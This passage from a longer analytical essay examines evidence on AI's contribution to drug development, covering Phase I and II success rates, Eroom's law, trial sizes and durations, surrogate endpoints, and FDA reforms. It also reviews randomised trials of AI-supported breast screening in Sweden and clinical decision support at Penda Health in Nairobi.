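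The usual explanation for the gap is that Phase I mainly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at producing well-behaved molecules but has not yet reduced the biological risk. The same pattern would also follow from Koller's complaint about keys for the wrong locks. PitchBook suggests that the Phase I results may reflect better choice of targets, but that seems unlikely, because a drug can pass Phase I without doing anything for the disease.

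### Later counts

The 2026 count of 117 AI-enabled medicines in human trials comes from *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology meeting. Five of its seven authors declared no commercial ties. The medicines belonged to 63 companies. IntuitionLabs reports that 60 of the medicines had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II.

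A drug can complete a trial and still fail it, so these numbers don't give a success rate. They also can't be combined with the earlier figures to show a trend, because Jayatunga and colleagues had already found ten drugs with Phase II results at the end of 2023, two more than Haque and colleagues found in 2026. The two teams must have used different definitions of "AI".

The newest companies have few programmes in human testing. Endpoints News reviewed 11 leading AI start-ups, mostly founded between 2018 and 2021, and found eight between them, with 21 expected by the end of 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the candidate closest to FDA approval is zasocitinib, the disputed psoriasis pill, with a decision due in early 2027.

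### What better success rates are worth

A drug has to pass all three phases, so its overall chance of success is the three success rates multiplied together. The FDA puts these rates at 70% for Phase I, about 33% for Phase II and 25% to 30% for Phase III, which would let only about 6% of drugs through. However, a study of 640 Phase III trials, cited in *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, found that 54% failed. Using its 46% success rate for Phase III raises the overall chance to 10.6%. Published estimates of the overall chance range from 7.9%, in *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, to 13.8% for all drugs and vaccines.

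The table shows what happens to 100 candidates entering Phase I under different assumptions. The costs are based on averages from Santoro (2026) in the University of Chicago publication ProMarket: $4 million for a Phase I trial, $13 million for Phase II and $20 million for Phase III.

| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Successes per 100 | Trial spending per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
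| Ordinary rates | 70% | 33% | 46% | 10.6 | $167 million |
| Phase I at the AI rate | 88% | 33% | 46% | 13.3 | $159 million |
| Perfect Phase I | 100% | 33% | 46% | 15.2 | $155 million |
| Phase II better by a quarter | 70% | 41% | 46% | 13.3 | $142 million |
| Phase II at 50% | 70% | 50% | 46% | 16.1 | $125 million |

The dollar figures are much too low, because Phase III trials often cost far more than $20 million and companies also count the cost of money tied up for years. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of about $671 million for taking a cancer drug through all three phases, including the cost of failures. But comparing the rows is still useful, because it shows that a better Phase II can produce the same number of successes as a better Phase I while saving about three times as much money.

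A drug that passes Phase I goes on to a more expensive trial. If AI keeps more candidates from failing Phase I because of toxicity, some of them will fail later, at greater expense, because they don't work. With a Phase I success rate of 88%, the cost of later trials rises from about $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion. Phase I also has less room to improve. Even if every drug passed it, fewer would get through all the trials than if half of them passed Phase II.

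BCG's own estimate is higher. According to Santoro, BCG calculated that AI's Phase I results, if nothing else improved, would roughly double a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. Most of the difference arises because BCG compared AI with a past Phase I success rate of about half. Compared with the FDA's 70%, the same results raise the overall chance by only a quarter.

On this arithmetic, an equal gain in the Phase III success rate would save slightly more than one in Phase II, because no further trial follows Phase III. But the easiest way to improve the Phase III rate is to test better drugs there, and multiplying the rates obscures this by treating the phases as independent. Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst who now runs the biotechnology company Etheros, calls that assumption nonsense in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. Companies run Phase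 II because its result helps to predict Phase III.

Scannell and John Mellnik therefore split each success rate, the chance that a drug passes a trial, into a sum of two parts. The first is the chance that the drug is good times the chance that the trial passes a good drug. The second is the chance that the drug is bad times the chance that the trial passes a bad one.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose 20 of 100 drugs entering Phase II work, and Phase II passes 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Then 32 drugs pass, and half of them work. If Phase III passes 90% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't, about 15 get through. The overall pass rates, 32% in Phase II and just under half in Phase III, are close to the ordinary ones in the table.

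Now suppose AI finds better targets, so that 40 of the 100 drugs work. Phase II passes 44 of the 100, a fairly small improvement on 32. But nearly three-quarters of those 44 work, so a larger share also passes Phase III, and about 29 drugs get through, almost twice as many as before. PitchBook's comparison of 40% with 29% would therefore be very good news if the difference wasn't luck.

### Eroom's law

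Drug companies have adopted impressive technology many times before, yet their productivity fell for decades. In 2012 Scannell and his co-authors pointed out that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law, which describes the steady doubling of computing power. At that rate, productivity falls to about a hundredth of its original level in sixty years. Over much of the same period, reading DNA, working out protein structures and designing drugs on computers all became far more efficient.

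The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the number has been roughly flat since then and has not started to rise.

The 2012 paper gave four causes. The first, which it called the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to improve on all the good older ones, most of which are now cheap. Regulators also became more cautious after disasters such as thalidomide, though Scannell now thinks they reflected what society wanted. Companies got used to solving problems by adding money and staff. Finally, they overestimated how much molecular biology and the mass screening of compounds would raise the odds that a drug works in people.

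AI acts most directly on the last of these, and it could reduce the need for staff. It does nothing about competition from old drugs. If anything, it would increase that competition, since each successful drug it helped develop would eventually become another cheap medicine for later ones to beat.

Eroom's law is also a crude measure. It counts approvals, so a drug that transforms the treatment of obesity counts the same as a cancer drug that gives patients a few extra months. AI could do a great deal of good without raising the number of approvals much.

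It could even push the number down for a while. Bruce Booth, a biotechnology investor who calls himself a believer in AI for biology, expects an abundance of AI-made candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problem. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, agrees and compares Phase II to a toll booth with one slow lane, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. Scannell already sees something similar in cancer research, where high prices drew in so much money that many candidates are now aimed at the same few targets. He suspects that failure rates have risen as a result, though he hasn't seen a proper analysis.

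### Why a better model beats faster screening

Scannell attributes the long decline mainly to poor predictive validity. Nearly all the drugs that fail in people had presumably worked in earlier tests on mice and cells.

Nobody needs persuading that a good model of a disease is better than a bad one. Scannell's less obvious finding is that a slightly better model is much better. Raising the correlation between a model's output and the clinical outcome by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect forecast and 0 a useless one.)

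A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose compounds vary in how useful they would be to patients, along a bell curve, and a laboratory test scores them with a correlation of 0.4. A company tests *N* compounds and picks the top scorer. Its expected usefulness, measured in standard deviations above the average compound, is

correlation × expected top score among *N* compounds

The top score rises very slowly as *N* grows. Among 10,000 compounds it is about 3.85, and among a million it is only 4.86.

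| Compounds tested | Correlation | Expected usefulness of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |

So screening a hundred times faster gives almost the same improvement as using a test that is a little more like a patient. Doing both would give 2.43. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology and then use AI to do more of it, but he advises some of them and so has an interest in their success.

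He worries about AI being applied to whatever test is easiest to automate. Feeding it data from poor models, he says, "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". It also increases the number of right answers, but their share stays just as low. Because a company can afford to take only a few compounds into human trials, a longer list of candidates doesn't help much unless that share improves.

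Scannell gives an example of the opposite approach. In the early 1970s, James Black's team was looking for drugs to reduce stomach acid and did some of its testing in living animals. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but it measured stomach acid, the amount of drug in the body and side effects all at once. When companies later switched to fast tests of binding to a single protein, they often found compounds that were potent but bad in every other way.

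Companies invest less in better disease models than the models' value would seem to justify, and Scannell blames incentives. Scientists who admit that their disease model is poor risk losing their project. The financial models that companies use to value drugs don't account for the quality of decisions, so they can't show what a better test would be worth. It is also hard to know how valid a disease model is until drugs that passed it have succeeded or failed in people, and for diseases with no effective drugs there may be no successes to check it against.

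### "Disappointingly limited"

The most prominent assessment of AI's record so far is a Perspective published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. Bender and colleagues adapted the economist Robert Solow's remark about computers to ask why AI is visible everywhere in the drug industry except in the productivity statistics. They called the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited". Scannell is a co-author, so the Perspective and his interview shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

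In the Perspective's model, improving the odds of success around Phase II would help most. Shaywitz, another co-author, writes that much AI work is instead concentrated on finding hits and ligands, far earlier in the process, where data are plentiful and the problems are easier to model. He compares this to looking for lost keys under the streetlight.

The Perspective also criticises how researchers judge their models. Two programs with the same overall accuracy can suit different jobs, one spotting the few compounds worth pursuing and the other rejecting dangerous ones. High accuracy also changes nothing if the company would have made the same choices without the program. A fairer test would be whether the program changed which experiments the scientists ran or which weak projects they stopped. By that standard, many published results about AI in drug discovery don't yet bear on whether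 it produces more medicines.

With so few Phase II results, the industry's statistics would look much the same whether AI had improved the odds of success moderately or not at all, so they don't show that AI has had no effect.

### Whether it is too soon to judge

Defenders of AI reply that trials take years, and they are right about approvals. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase I to approval for drugs that succeed. At that pace, DSP-1181, which entered human trials in January 2020, would not have won approval until around the middle of 2030, even if it had been an excellent drug. The lack of an approved AI drug in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence against the technology.

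However, the delay is a fair objection to promises about speed. Primack and Rychlewski quote the Perspective's answer that many of AI's supporters had said these timelines would get meaningfully shorter. The delay also doesn't explain an ordinary success rate in Phase II, where results usually take two years or less. Political causes of delay don't explain it either. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) mentions trade disputes and a threatened ban on advertising medicines to the public, which might discourage investment but wouldn't stop a drug from working.

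A stronger reply is that the drugs in these counts were designed with older AI. A compound that had finished Phase I by December 2023 had usually spent one to three years in cell and animal tests before that, so its designers had mostly finished by 2022, and often well before. The typical company that Haque and colleagues studied took 6.5 years from its founding to its first human trial. The success rates therefore provide almost no evidence about current models, and none about Amodei's virtual biologist. If newer AI is better at choosing targets, the rates understate what it can do. If it is mainly better at designing molecules, where much of the visible progress has been, the Phase II rate may not change. The same reply will apply to every future generation of models, since the latest will always be too new to have trial results.

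Other biases make AI look better than it is. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues note that most AI programmes work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. That would raise the Phase I success rate regardless of what AI contributed. Well-proven targets should also help in Phase II, so a typical success rate of 40% in that phase is slightly worse than it looks.

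Repurposed drugs have a similar effect, because many have already been through safety tests. They made up most of the AI pipeline before 2020, according to *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, so they were probably a large share of the compounds that had finished Phase I by 2023. Much of the information also came from the companies themselves, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out. Companies announce successes promptly and may drop a failure without explanation, as happened with DSP-1181.

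A few biases work in the opposite direction. Some companies abandon drugs to save money, and a count may record these as failures. The large share of cancer drugs among AI-discovered drugs probably makes little difference. About half of the trials of AI-discovered drugs are in cancer, where only 3.4% of drugs entering trials succeed, compared with 20.9% elsewhere, but the overall average of 13.8% implies that roughly 40% of ordinary drugs are for cancer too.

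More Phase II results would settle the question better than arguing over the biases. In the invented example, the difference between a 44% success rate and a 32% one meant almost twice as many working medicines. Researchers would need results for about 120 drugs to detect that difference reliably. Haque and colleagues found roughly that many AI-enabled treatments in human trials of any kind, and only eight had completed Phase II.

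## Past trials and approvals: how far testing in people can be shortened

Amodei's forecast allows about a year to develop an excellent medicine, but trials alone usually take far longer. On average, the three phases last almost 12 years for cancer drugs and almost eight for others, according to Tufts University figures in CenterWatch's *Oncology Trials Outpacing Rest of the Field in Complexity and Duration*. Amodei argues that much of this time is spent measuring drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". A drug with a large, obvious benefit would need a smaller trial, and regulators would find it easier to approve.

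### How many patients a trial needs

Statistics support him on the size of trials. Suppose 20% of patients improve on the existing treatment, and a company hopes that 25% will improve on its new drug. Researchers randomly divide patients into two groups, called arms, and give each arm a different treatment. Even if the treatments are equally good, one arm will usually do slightly better by luck, so the trial has to be large enough for researchers to distinguish a real difference from chance.

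Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, explain how researchers work out the number. They choose a significance level, usually 5%, which is the risk they accept of finding a difference when there is none. They also choose the power, often 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. That size is the effect size, here the gap between the two response rates (the shares of patients who improve). With these conventional choices, a slightly simplified version of the formula gives the number of patients needed in each arm:

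7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two response rates and *p* is their average. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Distinguishing a 25% response rate from a 20% one takes about 1,094 patients per arm. If the new drug helped 60% of patients instead of 25%, 24 per arm would be enough, mainly because the gap would be eight times as wide and the formula divides by the square of the gap.

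The table shows how long such trials would take if hospitals recruited 50 patients a month. The totals include the wait for the last patient's result.

| Response rate on the new drug (20% on the old one) | Patients per arm | Time to recruit both arms | Total if the outcome takes 3 months | Total if the outcome takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,094 | 44 months | 47 months | 104 months |
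| 30% | 294 | 12 months | 15 months | 72 months |
| 40% | 83 | 3 months | 6 months | 63 months |
| 60% | 24 | 1 month | 4 months | 61 months |

The stronger drug cuts the trial from nearly four years to four months if the outcome appears within three months, which strongly supports Amodei's case. But if the outcome takes five years to appear, the same drug shortens the trial by less than half, and the trial still takes five years.

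A trial of 48 people would also reveal little about safety. If a side effect kills one patient in 1,000, researchers need to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Doctors might accept that uncertainty in a drug for a deadly cancer and keep monitoring patients after approval, but they would be much less willing to accept it in a pill that healthy people take for decades to prevent dementia.

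### Waiting for the outcome

In a 2026 interview, Amodei speculated that trials would take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project called Clinical Trial Abundance, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her reply centers on the long wait for results, since patients' bodies still need time to process a drug and develop side effects, however confident its designers are. Transformer gives the example of a cancer treatment meant to keep people in complete remission for at least five years.

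Teslo's distinction leaves out effect size, which changes how many patients a trial has to recruit. Researchers can also stop a trial early if the benefit is overwhelming. Teslo accepts this but doesn't think it solves the general problem. Enough patients in the comparison arm still have to get worse for anyone to see that patients on the drug are doing better.

Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is her best example. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase III trials of its drugs succeed, compared with an average of about 58% in the figures she uses. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, companies typically have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

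A strong drug has the same problem, because fractures are rare. Suppose 4% of untreated patients break a hip within three years and a new drug halves that to 2%. That is a large benefit, but the difference is only two percentage points, so the formula gives about 1,141 patients per arm, more than for the drug that barely worked. Even if a drug prevented every hip fracture, its trial would need nearly 200 patients per arm and take three years.

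Slow trials also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA had accepted quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of approvals for solid tumours. Other differences between the diseases could explain part of the gap. But if the study is roughly right, better AI-designed drugs will arrive first for diseases where trials can show results quickly, and late for ageing, where Amodei hopes for some of the largest gains.

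### Where the time goes

Follow-up is one of several waits. Before the first human trial, US companies take an average of 380 days from requesting an FDA meeting about their Investigational New Drug application (IND) to submitting it, according to a health department figure reported by IntuitionLabs. The recruitment times in the table below come from IntuitionLabs' *Clinical Trial Delays*.

| Step | Reported time | How AI might shorten it |
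|---|---|---|
| Preparing the first application | 380 days on average | Drafting documents, predicting toxicity and doses |
| FDA review of that application | 30 days | Little left to save |
| Ethics review, contracts and opening hospital sites | Varies widely | Choosing sites, preparing paperwork |
| Recruiting for Phase III | Median 18 months in 2016–19, up from about 13 in 2008–11 | Finding eligible patients, reducing the number needed |
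| Following patients | 12 weeks in rentosertib's Phase II trial, 3 to 5 years in osteoporosis trials that count fractures | Finding an earlier outcome to measure |
| FDA review for approval | Target of 6 or 10 months, after a 60-day check of a new drug's file | Checking data and drafting answers |

The best measurements of AI's effect concern recruitment. In a randomised trial that Unlu and colleagues published in JAMA in 2025, staff recruiting for a heart failure study enrolled 35 people when a language model read the medical records first, and 19 when they searched by hand. Each group started with more than 2,000 possible candidates. The model nearly doubled enrolment over the same period, though only for one study at one hospital system. If a company could halve an 18-month recruitment period this way, it would save nine months out of a path that takes eight years or more.

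Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor, doubts that AI will affect the hardest parts of running a trial. He told Primack and Rychlewski that he expected it to help with statistics, closing the database and writing documents for the FDA. Companies would still have to negotiate with hundreds or thousands of sites and enrol patients at each. Capable AI agents might well take over the paperwork involved, but hospitals would still need nurses, beds and willing patients.

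### What the pandemic showed

Amodei's main precedent for fast trials is the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which he says took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. The FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine and a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech for emergency use in December 2020, nine months after Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer, and granted full approval later. The nine months also leave out the years scientists had spent studying mRNA and related coronaviruses before the pandemic.

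Companies saved much of the time by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. Pfizer and BioNTech ran early and late testing under a single trial plan. Regulators examined data as they arrived, and manufacturers made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government committed more than $10 billion to its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, which took on much of the financial risk.

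Drug companies seldom do this because most candidates fail. If one drug in ten succeeds and a company builds a factory for each before the results arrive, it pays for ten factories to use one. If five in ten succeed, it pays for two factories per success, which might be worth it to reach patients a year sooner. A higher chance of success can therefore speed up development by reducing the financial risk of overlapping the steps, an effect Teslo overlooks by strictly separating success from speed.

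The vaccine trials also had plenty of infections to count. Pfizer and BioNTech started their main trial in late July and enrolled about 43,000 people. By mid-November, 170 had developed COVID-19 after the full course, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. If the virus had been spreading a tenth as fast, the researchers would have needed roughly ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. A few years earlier, teams testing a Zika vaccine had too few infections to measure protection because the epidemic had faded.

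Amodei's two-month target would have required a different standard of evidence. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after the second. Those two steps alone take nearly three months. With thousands of people dying every day, it might have been right to accept less evidence. The case for doing so is much weaker for a disease that people can live with for years.

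A treatment trial from the same year counts against his explanation of why trials are slow. British researchers set up the RECOVERY trial in nine days and recruited 10,000 hospital patients with COVID-19 in two months, according to Xtalks' *World Clinical Trials Day 2026 Looks at the Science, Setbacks and Systems* (2026). They found that dexamethasone, a cheap old steroid, reduced deaths within 28 days from 25.7% to 22.9%. That difference is smaller than the one between 25% and 20%, yet the researchers had the result about three months after enrolling the first patient. Hospitals were full of eligible patients, busy staff had little extra work to do for the trial, and the outcome took only four weeks to measure. Better organisation can evidently speed up trials of drugs with modest effects too, if the outcome can be measured soon after treatment.

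### Approving a drug on an earlier sign

When an outcome takes a long time to appear, researchers can measure a surrogate endpoint instead. Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval pathway has let a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict real benefit. The company then normally has to confirm the benefit in a further trial. HIV is the great success of this approach. Changes in patients' blood tests predicted survival well, and effective drugs reached dying people years earlier as a result.

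In cancer the record is mixed. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (JAMA, 2024) followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, counting each use of a drug separately. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life in 20 cases, or 43%. The FDA had nonetheless converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided. The other 26 treatments may still help patients, since some confirmatory trials had not finished and others measured only another surrogate, but patients didn't yet know whether these drugs would help them live longer or better.

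A surrogate can also mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But in a later placebo-controlled trial that counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on placebo.

That disaster explains why it takes so much data to validate a surrogate. Even if patients with a worse reading do worse, a drug that improves the reading may not help them. Researchers therefore need trials that ran long enough to measure the final outcome as well as the surrogate, preferably for several drugs, so that they can check whether drugs that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome.

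So AI could shorten human trials by finding better surrogates, but it needs data from human trials to find them, and those trials run at today's pace. Transformer calls this "a bit circular". Existing data could partly solve the problem. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures, which the FDA agreed to in December 2025. She says the obstacles were scattered trial data, companies with little reason to pay for the work, and a slow and opaque FDA process, rather than the science. AI could help analyse pooled records like these if their owners agreed to share them. Many other results are missing altogether. Xtalks reports that in 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers to submit results from over 3,000 registered trials.

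Records of past trials are least useful for the advances Amodei hopes for most. No drug has yet been shown to slow human ageing, so researchers have no successful trials against which to check a surrogate for it. He also expects AI to create entirely new kinds of treatment. A surrogate validated for one kind of drug may fail for another that works differently, as the heartbeat drugs failed despite a strong link between the symptom and death. The first few treatments of each new kind would probably need slow trials, and researchers could use what they learned from those to test later ones.

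### Two plans for reform

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that drugs often don't work and often aren't safe. He argued that without reform, there would be more AI-designed drugs than the system could handle. He asked regulators to decide now what proof they would need before letting AI replace some tests, so that they could adopt the new methods as soon as the methods worked.

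He lists six possible uses. AI might predict how a drug moves through the body and acts there, whether it is toxic, and which doses are worth testing. It might help validate biological markers and develop surrogate endpoints. It might supply a "synthetic control arm", in which data from earlier patients or a model's predictions replace some of the comparison group. Most of these would save time before the first human dose or reduce the number of patients, but only better markers and surrogates would shorten the wait for a slow outcome.

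The risk of a synthetic control arm depends heavily on how well the drug works. If the earlier patients were slightly sicker, their response rate might be 20% when a proper comparison group's would have been 25%. An ineffective drug with a 25% response rate would then look like a modest success. The same error would hardly matter for a drug that helped 60% of patients. Amodei's proposals are therefore safer for the excellent drugs he predicts than for the mediocre ones that companies mostly have today.

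He also wants more radical forms of accelerated approval for treatments that "work really well out of the blue". These are hard to recognise in advance, since every company believes its drug is one of them. *AI in Medicine* (2026), an article from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre, sensibly suggests that regulators require a randomised human trial whenever nothing else can resolve the uncertainty. It also recommends that they check any model used for approval against real patients' outcomes and keep monitoring the drug afterwards.

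Teslo would start with more and faster early trials. She points out that large Phase III trials mainly confirm whether a drug works, whereas researchers learn from small early trials how it behaves in people. AI systems in drug development have learned mostly from data on cells and animals, so human data from early trials could improve the next round of designs. She wants the United States to copy Australia, where an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. Riskier treatments, such as new gene therapies, would get closer scrutiny. Industry leaders told her that Australian sites begin dosing about twice as fast as American ones, though informal interviews are weak evidence.

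The two plans are compatible, and both include better surrogate endpoints. Teslo's seems the better one to start with because it doesn't depend on AI predictions that nobody has yet validated, and it would produce some of the data needed to validate them. By itself, though, it would shorten the development of any single drug by perhaps only a year.

### What the FDA has changed

American policy has moved some way towards both plans. In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers that promise selected priority drugs a final review within one to two months, though IntuitionLabs' *FDA Leadership Shakeup* (2026) notes that a voucher guarantees neither approval nor any particular timetable. Eglovitch's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency announced two studies, run by AstraZeneca and Amgen, that will send it safety signals and other results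 as they emerge. Faster reporting could close the gaps between phases, when companies collect data and wait for a decision, but trials would still have to wait for patients' outcomes.

The FDA has also clarified how much manufacturing data it needs before a Phase I trial. Companies had been submitting more than necessary, and the agency estimates that sending less could save them six to 12 months. Draft guidance would let companies use computer models of biology to choose the first human dose for some new therapies, much as Amodei proposed. A rule issued in September 2026 recognises scientifically valid alternatives to animal tests, including some that use AI, but leaves the standard of evidence unchanged.

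The FDA has traditionally expected two late-stage trials for approval, but revised draft guidance explains when one rigorous trial with supporting evidence may be enough. Running one trial would cost less and need fewer patients, but it may save little time because companies often run the two at once. It would also weaken the protection against chance results. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug will look significantly better than placebo in about one trial in 40, but in both of two separate trials only about once in 1,600, so the supporting evidence would have to make up for the lost protection.

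The most direct attempt to speed up early trials is a pilot programme that the FDA (2026) opened to applications on 15 September. Companies will work with outside institutions, such as academic medical centres, that help them prepare the first application, and the FDA will comment on each part as it becomes ready. Mikhail, who runs the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological medicines, had explained the thinking earlier in the summer in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*. He wrote that Phase I trials can take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. He blamed unclear requirements, a single advisory meeting that had to settle everything, and delays at hospitals after the FDA had given permission.

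The formal 30-day review stays the same. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, reports that the agency expects some of the largest time savings to come from ethics review and hospital contracts, which could go ahead while it reviews the application. Companies would still need the FDA's permission, so the pilot stops well short of the Australian system. The MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) supports the aim but warns that the outside institutions could add cost, complexity and conflicts of interest unless the FDA defines their role clearly.

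The first applications under the pilot are due in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026), so it has no results yet. If the pilot works, a new osteoporosis drug might reach its first volunteer a year earlier. Its maker could then shorten the later trials by measuring bone density instead of waiting for enough people to break bones. A company testing a drug against ageing has no accepted surrogate, so it would still face the long wait.

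## Trials of AI in clinics, at home and in everyday tasks

AI could also improve people's lives without new medicines, by finding disease earlier, catching clinicians' mistakes, answering patients' questions or saving time. These uses are often easier to test than a new drug, because the software already exists and a busy group of clinics can enrol thousands of patients in a few months. Several large randomised trials have reported results, but most measured intermediate outcomes, such as correct diagnoses or shorter consultations, rather than patients' health.

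### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, which two radiologists normally read. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or reading supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. AI support cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% and led them to find 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

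Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These tend to be more aggressive. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was at most 20% worse than the usual system, and the 18% upper limit was narrowly within that margin.

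Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. These totals are approximate and derived from the published rates.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The researchers assigned women at random to two groups of the same size, so about as many in each must have had breast cancer when they were screened. But the AI group had 65 more diagnoses, so the other group presumably had a similar number of cancers that nobody had found yet. The next round of screening will probably find some of them, in which case AI allowed women in its group to start treatment earlier. Others might never have caused any trouble, and treating such cancers does harm. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening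 had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would have fallen by about 76 instead of 11.

MASAI didn't measure whether fewer women died, which would take far more women and many more years. The interval cancer rate is a surrogate for deaths, though a better one than the number of cancers found. The trial's most reliable result is that radiologists could do a little over half the usual reading without missing many more cancers. False alarms didn't increase. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so the reduced workload is a real benefit, and many Swedish regions have begun using the method.

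### A second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning, for example that an antibiotic looks unnecessary. The clinician has to read the warning before continuing but still makes the decision.

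Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool over 39,849 visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) reported that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Independent doctors judged the errors from the written records, and because the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the improvement may have been in the records rather than the care. When staff later telephoned patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance.

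A randomised trial then measured patients' health directly. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first to do so for generative AI. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

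After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The estimate changed direction partly because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw clinicians without the tool and 90 saw clinicians with it, while at another the numbers were 401 and 1,088. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages are misleading. The adjusted result was still compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

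Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits judged the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better, but this didn't clearly improve patients' health, for several plausible reasons. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 of the 1,000 red alerts that the experts examined, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' responses to those alerts were unjustified. Penda's care was also already unusually good, because it audited its clinics and gave staff feedback. The same tool might achieve more in a worse clinic, or less in a rural one where its advice would be harder to follow.

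The trial does not rule out a small but worthwhile benefit. Its best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The model cost four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, each failure avoided would cost about $8, not counting building and maintaining the system. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

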